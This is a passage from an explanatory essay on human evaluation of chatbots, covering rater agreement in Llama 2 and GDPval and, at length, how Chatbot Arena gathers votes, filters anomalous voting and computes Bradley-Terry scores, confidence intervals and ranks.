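Raters agreed modestly on helpfulness, with AC2 ranging from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was lowest when two models had similar win rates, as Llama 2 and ChatGPT did. In a separate safety test, in which three raters scored answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Agreement was higher there partly because violations were rare. It was lower in batches where a model often broke the safety rules, as expected if the high agreement comes mostly from easy, safe answers.

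*Llama 2* lists four limits of its human evaluation. The prompts cover far fewer uses than people have for a chatbot, and they include no coding or reasoning tasks. Raters judge only the last answer in a conversation, though having people complete a whole task and rate the experience would be more informative. Human verdicts are subjective and noisy, so other prompts or instructions could give a different result. The paper also describes factual questions that both models answered correctly, where raters chose Llama 2's answer for its style. Winning on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a model makes things up less.

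Comparisons also become harder as chatbots improve. Over 14 batches of training comparisons, Meta's annotators marked more and more pairs as nearly equal because both answers were good. Telling two strong models apart takes more comparisons, or raters who can see differences that most people would miss.

### Professionals as raters

GDPval uses hired raters. The full set contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations done mostly on a computer, and each task requires a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or report. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (the average was 14), who had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation received the request and its source files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional.

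In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, with experts judging its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Even experts' verdicts therefore reflect presentation as well as correctness, and presentation can be easy to fix. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors, among other things, raised its win rate by about five points.

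The experts agreed 71% of the time, no more often than OpenAI's contractors had on much simpler requests. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work to be better in 23% of the new ratings. They rated it bad or worse in about 29%, including 3% in which they called it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In most of the rest, they considered it usable but weaker. A plain win rate leaves out that difference, since a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one each count as one loss.

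Scores have since risen a lot. Arora's (2025) blog post *GDPVAL*, which also looks at GPT-5.2's work, discusses a rate of 70.9% against professionals, and updated results put the top model at roughly 74%, with ties included. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, points out that the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate for wins plus ties, so it helps to check which one a headline uses.

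None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, a news site, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks are still used in cheaper evaluations. One of these, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, but that rating doesn't measure the share of tasks a model does as well as a professional would.

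*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) keeps the comparison with a professional's work, on tasks such as a profit-and-loss report for a music tour, but has a Gemini model choose the winner. As a check, it compares three model judges and finds that any two gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. These rates are similar to the experts' 71%, but they measure only how often the models agree with one another, which they could do even if they shared a bias toward polished formatting.

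### Cost, speed and repeatability

In GDPval, experts grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. The team took three outputs from each model for each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes and $86 each, these would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The true cost could be lower, because experts grade a task faster the second time, or higher, because experienced professionals earn more than the median.

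Ordinary chat answers take far less time to judge. Meta's comparison with ChatGPT needed about 12,500 verdicts. If each took two minutes, as long-form answers did for Krishna and colleagues' volunteers, the work would take around 420 hours. A large company can pay for that, but it is too slow for the dozens of small decisions involved in training a model. Meta therefore used its reward models to choose between versions during development, and had people check the major ones.

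Repeating an evaluation is difficult even for someone who can pay for it, because the raters change even if the prompts don't. Bai and colleagues' pool of crowdworkers shifted during their project, and they thought its quality had probably improved, which complicates any comparison between early and late models. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 tasks along with an automated grader that anyone can run. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other, but the researchers still recommend using experts. Model judges do worse on some other kinds of rating. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) asked people to rate their experience of working with a model. GPT-5.2 reproduced those ratings with only 51.5% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. It was given only the text, while the people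 were also rating how the interaction had gone.

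## How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena avoids most of the cost of hired raters by giving people free use of chatbots and asking them to vote on the answers. Visitors write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to guess what a customer meant. However, the organisers give up control, because they don't screen or train the voters or tell them what "better" means.

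Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened on 24 April 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on 50 models. The project became a company, now called Arena, in 2025 and announced that May that it had passed three million votes. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard alone listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). The company makes its money by selling evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its revenue at $100 million a year and noted that its customers include AI labs, so some of the developers it ranks also pay it.

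### One battle from start to finish

A battle begins when a visitor types a prompt into an empty text box. Chiang and colleagues offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted variety and thought people would be keener to ask their own questions. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. If the visitor can't choose between the first answers, they can send a follow-up to the same two models. Few people did so in the early data, where conversations averaged 1.3 turns.

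The visitor then has four choices: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. Early scoring code, quoted in the forum thread *Human level representation?*, started by ehalit, gave each model half a win for either of the last two. Two excellent answers would therefore have had the same effect on the ranking as two useless ones.

The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count, and neither do votes from a separate mode in which users choose both models. By May 2025 the site had shown users tens of millions of pairs of answers and received about three million votes, so the rankings depend on the minority of battles in which users voted.

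After voting, the visitor can continue the conversation but should expect two new models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that both new models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen.

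About 70% of votes in that period were the first in their conversation, though one conversation had 118 votes. From the second vote onwards, Google's Gemini models won less often and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini's decline was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous winning answer. A later vote therefore partly measures how well a model continues a conversation that a different model started.

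Pairwise votes suit a crowd with no shared grading standard. If visitors scored answers individually, one might give most of them 9 out of 10 and another 6, and a model rated more often by the generous visitor would look better than it was. In a comparison, the same person judges two answers to the same prompt, so the person's generosity and the prompt's difficulty cancel out. Cancelling out difficulty matters because the models answer different questions from one day to the next. However, a win doesn't show whether the winning answer was good.

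### How the site chooses a pair

A leaderboard of 427 models has 90,951 possible pairs, although many of the older models have retired. Some pairs are more informative than others. If one model nearly always beats another, the next vote between them will add little. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues used an active sampling rule, which favours the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most:

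chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has already had and v is the estimated variance of its results. The first term measures the current uncertainty about the pair's win rate, and the second measures what it would be after one more battle. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. Closely matched pairs are also more likely to come up, because their results are harder to predict.

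To test the rule, the team estimated the models' strengths from 213,576 real votes and then simulated new battles. Estimating the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with active sampling. For the models' overall scores, which most people look at, the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

The current rule is simpler. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since 30 April 2026, each public model normally has the same chance of selection, but Arena can show new and leading models more often. New models need votes quickly because Arena publishes a score only after at least 1,000. Arena shows leading models more often partly for commercial reasons. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) explained that doing so gives users a better experience.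 Arena probably lost little precision by moving closer to uniform sampling, since active sampling had saved little on overall scores.

Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. The rest may include an unreleased model that a developer is testing under a codename.

Some pairs of models meet more often than others, and Arena corrects for this when it calculates scores. If one pair meets ten times as often as another, each vote on that pair counts about a tenth as much. This stops frequent pairings from dominating the result, but scores for models with few battles remain less certain because they rest on fewer votes.

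### Which votes Arena discards

The largest filter limits repeated prompts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that since July 2025 the company has kept only a limited number of conversations for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes. The filter matches identical text, so a reworded copy of a popular prompt would probably get through.

Another filter removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which models are answering, for example by asking "What is your name?" In 2024 Chiang and colleagues searched for words such as "Claude" and "OpenAI". Arena now uses a language model to check prompts for these attempts, which account for less than 4% of votes. Neither method can catch a voter who recognises a model by its style.

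In September 2025 Arena also began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, without announcing how many votes this affected. Chiang and colleagues had described one such test in 2024. It compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models and calculates a p-value, a measure of how unusual the vote is. A vote for a model that wins only 10% of battles against that opponent can have a p-value of about 0.1. The test then combines the user's first j votes into one number:

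M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

One vote for an underdog is not suspicious, but ten in a row with p-values of 0.1 give an M of 46. The threshold after ten votes is about 35 at the stricter of the two settings the team tried, so the test would flag this user. The test checks M at five random points in a user's first 100 votes, which makes it harder for a cheater to vote honestly only when being checked.

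The team tried the test on 25 ordinary users and 25 anomalous users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent 100 times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly. It missed the other 12, partly because some anomalous users behaved normally much of the time. The paper reports a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged users who were anomalous, not the share of anomalous users who were flagged.

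These filters seem to do more to protect individual scores than to change the overall order. When Arena applied them more consistently across its data in January 2026, the rankings changed very little, though Arena warned that models with few votes could shift more.

### Battles inside direct chats

Many visitors to the site chat with one model of their choice, normally without voting. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these direct chats into battles between two randomly selected models. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat (Arena, 2026). Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May.

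The change brought in many more votes. These battles come in the middle of a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Users may skip the vote, but Arena discards skipped battles, so every vote it keeps from a direct chat is a clear choice between A and B.

It also introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. For instance, if someone had been talking to a Claude model before the battle began, another Claude model would have an advantage. The second bias could arise because models continue more smoothly from text like their own, as the Gemini results from 2025 suggest, or because the user chose that company's model and likes its style.

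Arena corrects for both biases in the Bradley-Terry model, which turns votes into scores. It adds one term for the left-hand advantage in these battles and another for the advantage of sharing a maker with the model that wrote the earlier turns. The calculation estimates how much each advantage raises the chance of winning and attributes the remaining difference to the models themselves. But a single term for shared makers corrects only for the average advantage, and the 2025 data suggest models differ in how much the earlier conversation affects them. The score of any model with an unusually large or small advantage would still contain some bias.

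### Checking the crowd against experts

Most voters don't look up facts before they choose. To find out how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge the same answers without seeing the models' names, and to check factual claims with a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes.

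| | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agrees with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, by crowd votes | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, by expert votes | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the crowd and the experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because the prompt had no correct answer and either response was defensible. The gap was wide in the battles with Llama 2 13B, but in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the crowd agreed with one expert more often than the two experts agreed with each other.

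The raw agreement rates overstate how well voters agreed on individual battles, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of them. If the crowd and the first expert had voted independently in the Llama 2 battles, each choosing GPT-4 Turbo at their actual rate, they would have agreed about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, ignoring ties). The observed rate was 72.8%. Much of the agreement could therefore come from a general preference for GPT-4 Turbo, without agreement about which of its answers were bad.

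The win rates are more reassuring, since both the crowd and the experts put GPT-4 Turbo clearly ahead of each opponent. The crowd saw a smaller lead, as would happen if some votes were careless, because careless votes pull every win rate towards 50%. The study is therefore good evidence that the crowd can tell a strong model from a much weaker one, but less convincing evidence that it can tell apart the models at the top of the November 2026 leaderboard. Based on their scores, the first model there would beat the fifteenth only about 55% of the time.

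### Prompt categories

The kind of prompt also affects how well a vote separates two models. Chiang and colleagues sorted the early prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a model judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations and ratings. For example, one user asked which of two films came out first, and both models gave the same correct answer. A leaderboard with many such questions would make the models look more alike than they are on difficult work.

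Arena therefore publishes separate rankings for different kinds of prompt. In LMArena's 2025 data, the shares were:

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Several turns | 17.8% |
| Long prompts | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt can belong to several categories. A language model assigns many of the labels, so the size of a category depends partly on the model used. When LMArena replaced the labelling model with a stricter one, the share of prompts labelled as instruction following fell sharply. The newer model identified only about 60% of the prompts that a panel of four larger models had labelled as hard.

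Arena Expert, a more selective category introduced in November 2025, contains the 5.5% of prompts that require the deepest and most specific reasoning. Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply than the hard prompts do. However, each model has far fewer votes in this category. Arena introduced eight occupational categories at the same time, including medicine, law and government, and mathematics. Their sizes vary. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 3,086,586 votes for software and IT services, a third of the text total.

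Categories can correct for an unusual mix of prompts but not of voters. Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. The audience has since broadened, at least in language. English accounted for 77% of conversations in the 2024 paper but only slightly more than half in mid-2025.

### Voting on code, searches and data analysis

Arena changed what voters see when it applied the method to coding. In Copilot Arena, programmers choose between two suggested completions while they work in their own code editor, and Arena had collected more than 10,000 such battles by November 2024. WebDev Arena followed in December. It runs the code from both models and shows the two finished web pages side by side (Willison, 2024, *WebDev Arena*). Voters can click the buttons to see whether they work, even if they can't read the code.

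Arena added a leaderboard for chatbots that search the web in August 2025 and one for questions about uploaded PDF files in March 2026. Voting for its video leaderboards began on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on clips that others had requested. Since the move to Arena's own site, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied Chatbot Arena's format to data science at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Users upload their own data and compare two complete analyses, with charts, code and a written report. They choose one of the two models, and the platform picks the other, hides both names and shuffles the positions. Voters can give reasons, and the most common is that the winning analysis was more complete. In four months the platform collected 2,038 votes from 779 people on 12 models. Chatbot Arena was already receiving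 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024, but a typical vote there required reading only two answers of a few hundred words.

Long tasks make votes scarce, and Arena has started to supplement votes with other data. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. As well as votes, this leaderboard uses signs of success or failure in users' behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file or have to correct the agent. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists further additions that summer, including a ranking for factual accuracy and one that replaces new voters with reward models trained on millions of past votes. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures misbehaviour by agents.

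## How votes become scores and ranks

Ranking chatbots by win rate would be unfair on Chatbot Arena because each model has faced different opponents. A model that wins 55% of its battles against the current leaders may well be stronger than one that wins 70% against old models near the bottom. Models arrive and retire at different times, so Chatbot Arena can't have every pair meet equally often. A fair score has to account for the strength of each opponent, which also has to be estimated from that opponent's battles.

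### Elo ratings

Chess has the same problem, and its usual answer is the Elo rating. Chiang and colleagues borrowed it for Chatbot Arena's first leaderboard in May 2023, where Vicuna-13B led with 1169. Before each game, the gap between two ratings gives player A's expected score:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Afterwards, the system moves A's rating towards the actual result S_A, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

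new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

K sets how far one game can move a rating. Chess typically uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With K at 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal opponent but only about 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower. Losing to that weaker opponent lowers the player's rating by about 29 points.

Because each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the battles affects the final ratings. Suppose models A and B start level and each wins ten of their 20 battles. With K at 32, A finishes about 130 points behind if it wins the first ten and loses the last ten, and about 130 points ahead if the order is reversed. Giving later results more weight makes some sense in chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games are better evidence of their current strength. But a language model doesn't get better or worse between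 votes unless its developer changes it.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how the order of battles affects Elo ratings by simulating 1,000 battles between two models and shuffling the results. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the time. When the win rate was closer to 50%, a single ordering could put the weaker model ahead, especially with a large K. They found the same pattern in real human judgements, where ratings were consistent for two Flan models with a 64–36 split but volatile for two Dolly models with a 51–49 split.

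Their main advice was to average the ratings over at least 100 random orderings. This removes the effect of chance in the ordering, but it doesn't fix a K that is too small. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With K at 1, the averaged ratings wrongly placed B above A, 1454 to 1434. B had gained points by beating the weak model C, and the ratings changed too slowly to correct for those easy wins. With K at 16, A came out ahead, 1460 to 1453.

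Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, when it had just over 130,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues explained that the new model gave them much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add a theoretical reason, which is that scores updated one game at a time never settle on the models' true strengths, whereas scores fitted to all the games together do, provided that such strengths exist.

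### Fitting all the votes at once

The Bradley-Terry model, which reward models also use, has the same curve as Elo. A reward model computes a strength for each answer from the prompt and the answer's text, while a leaderboard fits one strength for each chatbot across all prompts.

Elo and Bradley-Terry differ in how they find those numbers. The Bradley-Terry fit looks for the set of strengths that makes the whole collection of votes most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood:

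L = sum over all votes of ln P(the winner beats the loser)

The order of the votes drops out, since a sum is the same in any order. There is no K to choose either.

For two models, the fit reproduces the observed win rate. If A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, the log-likelihood is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that A beats B. This is highest at p = 0.6. The odds are then 60 to 40, so the gap in strength is ln(60/40), or 0.405. On the Elo scale, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points.

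Now suppose B also beats C in 70 of 100 battles, a gap of about 147 points. Gaps add up under the Bradley-Terry model, so A should lead C by about 218 points. Adding gaps is equivalent to multiplying odds, and 1.5 times 2.33 gives odds of 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance that A beats C. This prediction requires no battles between A and C, which is useful on a leaderboard with hundreds of models, where many pairs have never battled.

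If A and C then fight 100 battles and A wins only 60, no set of strengths can match all three results. The best compromise puts A at 120 points, B at 96 and C at 0:

| | Observed | Predicted without the A–C battles | Predicted from all the battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% | 67% |

Each prediction in the last column is off by about seven percentage points. With 100 battles per pair, chance alone would produce a mismatch this large only about 2% of the time. If the same percentages held over 10,000 battles per pair, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, and the assumption that each model has a single strength would have to be wrong. The majorities are consistent, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C, but the Bradley-Terry model also requires the gap in strength between A and C to equal the gap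 between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

### What a point is worth

Only differences between Arena scores are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged, so the level is set by convention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. Another convention, taken from chess, is that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

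| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In early September 2026, the first two models on Arena's text leaderboard scored 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4. With a two-point lead, the first model would win about 503 of every 1,000 battles against the second. More than 100,000 head-to-head votes would be needed to distinguish that from an even split, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the gap between them.

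Gaps that look large on the leaderboard can be modest in practice. In a price comparison from autumn 2026, Arena listed Claude Fable 5 with a score of 1506 at $40 per million tokens, and the openly released GLM-5.3 Flash with a score of 1475 at $0.21. The 31-point gap implies that voters would choose Claude Fable 5's answer about 54% of the time. The gap could be wider on difficult prompts alone.

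### Ties and uneven pairings

The Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena made a tie count as half a win by entering each decisive vote as two wins and each tie as one win for each side. Ties therefore pull scores closer together. If model A wins 60 battles against model B, loses 40 and ties 50, it is credited with 85 wins out of 150, and its lead is 47 points instead of the 70 it would have without the ties. A 54% "expected win rate" on this scale includes wins plus half the ties, so the share of outright wins may be well below half.

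Chatbot Arena's organisers also suggested dropping ties. This spreads the scores out, but it discards the information that many voters saw no difference. Davidson's model is more complete because it gives ties their own probability. If d is A's strength minus B's, the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are proportional to e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and ν, where a larger ν means more ties. A pair of chatbots can then have both a clear favourite and many ties.

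Uneven pairing causes a subtler problem. If each model really had a single strength, the fit would give the right scores on average however often each pair met. Otherwise, the scores depend on how many times each pair met. If A and C in the earlier example met 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 60%, a fit to the raw votes would cut A's lead over B from 24 points to 3, even though the win rates among A, B and C would be unchanged.

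This is why Arena weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair meets. Chiang and colleagues write the weighted fit as:

L = sum over all votes of (1 / chance of choosing that pair) × ln P(the winner beats the loser)

In the example, the weights restore A's 24-point lead. The three results are still inconsistent, but the scores fitted to them no longer depend on how often each pair was compared. When every pair counts equally, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as ranking the models by average win rate. The raw win rate was misleading only because some pairs were compared more often than others.

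Weighting makes a rare pair's few votes count for a lot, so chance variation in them also has a large effect on the scores. When Arena adopted an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, the intervals around the scores became wider and more models were tied. Weighting also can't make up for votes that don't exist, which matters when Arena removes a model and no one can vote on it again.

### Confidence intervals and ranks

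Until July 2025, Arena calculated its confidence intervals with the bootstrap. This method draws votes at random from the real ones to make a new set of the same size, in which some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the scores again using the new set, and repeats the process many times. If a model's score falls between 1502 and 1512 in 95% of the repetitions, that range is its 95% interval. The bootstrap is simple and makes few assumptions, but repeatedly fitting scores to millions of votes takes a lot of computing.

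Arena now calculates the interval with a single formula. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a score estimated from a great many votes has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Arena reported that the results closely matched the bootstrap's with a fraction of the computation. The 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena had already favoured a formula of this kind because it gave narrower intervals in large samples.

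The formula in the 2024 paper is known as a "sandwich" estimate:

variance of the scores = H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / N

Here N is the number of votes, V measures how much individual votes differ in the direction they push the scores, and H measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the best-fitting scores. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, V and H are equal (up to sign) and the formula simplifies. The full formula still gives valid intervals when the model is wrong, which is Chiang and colleagues' main defence for using a model that may not hold exactly. In that case the intervals describe the best-fitting set of scores, and they can be very narrow even around a score that predicts some pairings badly.

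The intervals also assume that votes are independent, but one person may cast dozens. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that the variance of votes in a large 2024 release was about 1.7 times what it would be if they were independent, and 1.13 times in a smaller 2025 release. The usual correction would make the intervals about 30% wider for the older data and 6% wider for the newer.

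Arena turns intervals into ranks by counting the models that are clearly better:

rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

Suppose the two leaders from September 2026 are followed by models at 1500 ± 4 and 1493 ± 4. The interval for the model at 1500 extends up to 1504 and overlaps both leaders' intervals, so all three models share first place. The interval for the model at 1493 extends up to 1497. Both leaders' intervals lie entirely above that, but the interval for the model at 1500 starts at 1496, so the model at 1493 ranks third and no model ranks second.

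This rule is conservative about separating models. The scores 1507 ± 5 and 1500 ± 4 differ by seven points, and if their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is only about 6.4. A direct test would therefore find the difference statistically significant, while the overlap rule treats it as a tie. This is partly deliberate, because a long leaderboard offers many chances for error. With 427 models, about 21 of the 95% intervals would be expected to miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues therefore also calculated wider intervals that should contain all the true scores at once. Ranks based on these intervals are unlikely to be too low for any model but can easily be too high.

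### How few votes can change first place

An interval describes what would happen if chance had produced a somewhat different set of votes. Huang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the result. Because there are too many combinations to test, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. The search can miss a smaller set of votes, but refitting confirms every reversal it finds.

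Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets like this have the most influence because a vote's effect on the scores depends on how far the result is from the expected one. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score 19 times as much as a win.

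| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is less fragile because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, of very different strengths, so the contest for first place was probably less close. The same study found that rankings tended to be more fragile when the gaps between scores were small. The basketball result also suggests that a ranking can be fragile without poor judging, since 17 of nearly 110,000 NBA games decided which team came first.

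Arena's ranks already treat models with close scores as tied, which makes them less sensitive to the removal of a few votes. When Huang and colleagues used ranks based on bootstrap intervals, they had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change the set of models in first place, but that was still only 0.05% of the votes. Any rule with a cut-off has this weakness, since a very small change in the votes can break the tie between the leader and a model whose interval only just overlaps the leader's.

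A stronger reply is that, in practice, the votes that go missing aren't the ones whose loss would change the ranking most. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of votes at random, about 575 of them, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97. In every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials with 1% removed. The finding is therefore best read as a warning that a few bad or dishonest votes could change a close race for first place, not as evidence that the leaderboard as a whole is arbitrary. For a given gap between two models, the number of votes that must be removed to reverse their order also grows with the size of the dataset, and by late 2026 Arena had about 160 times as many votes.

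### Preferences that run in circles

If the assumption that each model has one strength is wrong, more votes won't fix the problem. The clearest failure would be a cycle, in which model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No ranking can represent all three results.

Cycles can arise even if every voter is consistent. For example, voters might rank three models A > B > C on code prompts, B > C > A on creative prompts and C > A > B on medical prompts. If each type makes up a third of the prompts, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Groups of voters with different tastes could produce the same result. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes both problems in the data for reward models, where different qualities can decide different comparisons and people want different things.

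Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested how far Chatbot Arena votes depart from a single strength per model. If gaps add up, the logarithms of the odds around any loop must sum to zero:

ln odds(A over B) + ln odds(B over C) + ln odds(C over A) = 0

In the earlier example, where A beat C only 60% of the time, the sum is 0.41 + 0.85 − 0.41, or 0.85. Xing split the results for 74 pairs of models, with 15,001 decisive votes, into a part that could be explained by giving each model a single strength and a circular part that couldn't. The circular part made up 4.2% of the total variation. In simulations where every model had a single strength, the circular part averaged 2.5% by chance alone and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

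So the circular part is probably real, but it's small. It also includes cases like the worked example, where the gaps don't add up but every model keeps its place in the order. In another analysis of Chatbot Arena data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head, even though the results broke stricter assumptions about order.

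However, a clear winner doesn't always come first in a Bradley-Terry ranking. Xing's example amounts to changing one number in the earlier table, so that B beats C 88% of the time instead of 70%. A still beats both B and C 60% of the time. In 100 battles per pair, A then has 120 wins and B has 128, so the fit puts B first although A beats it head to head. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. It suits someone who wants the model that does best against the whole field, but someone choosing only between A and B should pick A.

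Xing explains the circular part by voters' limited attention. Two answers may split the vote evenly because they are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that voters don't notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in strength. If errors are easier to spot in some pairings than in others, the gaps from different pairings won't add up consistently. The votes are consistent with this explanation, but Xing acknowledges that they can't confirm it, because mixing different prompts and voters can create the same pattern.

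In a much larger dataset of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the models' scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, a lead of about 105 points. Their results against opponents they both faced imply only 60.3%, or 73 points. Overall, the log-odds of a win between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns an expected win rate of 70% into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

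A likely reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks, so the comparison depends on the few things that differ. If the newer version is better at those, it wins consistently. Against an unrelated model, the voter's taste in tone or layout adds noise and pulls the result towards 50%. This fits poorly with the idea of limited attention, which would suggest that similar answers are harder to tell apart and should split the vote more evenly. The effect was smaller when Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Chatbot Arena does. The factor for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19, partly because related models also tie more often. A 2025 dataset with different models showed an effect in the same direction, but with wider margins of error.

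The same study contains the best evidence for the ranking. Correcting for the effect moved models by 2.2 points on average and none by more than eight, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the order. More flexible statistical models that allow cycles predicted unseen votes almost no better than plain Bradley-Terry scores. Adding terms for known influences, as style control does for length and formatting, shifts the scores but keeps the Bradley-Terry structure.

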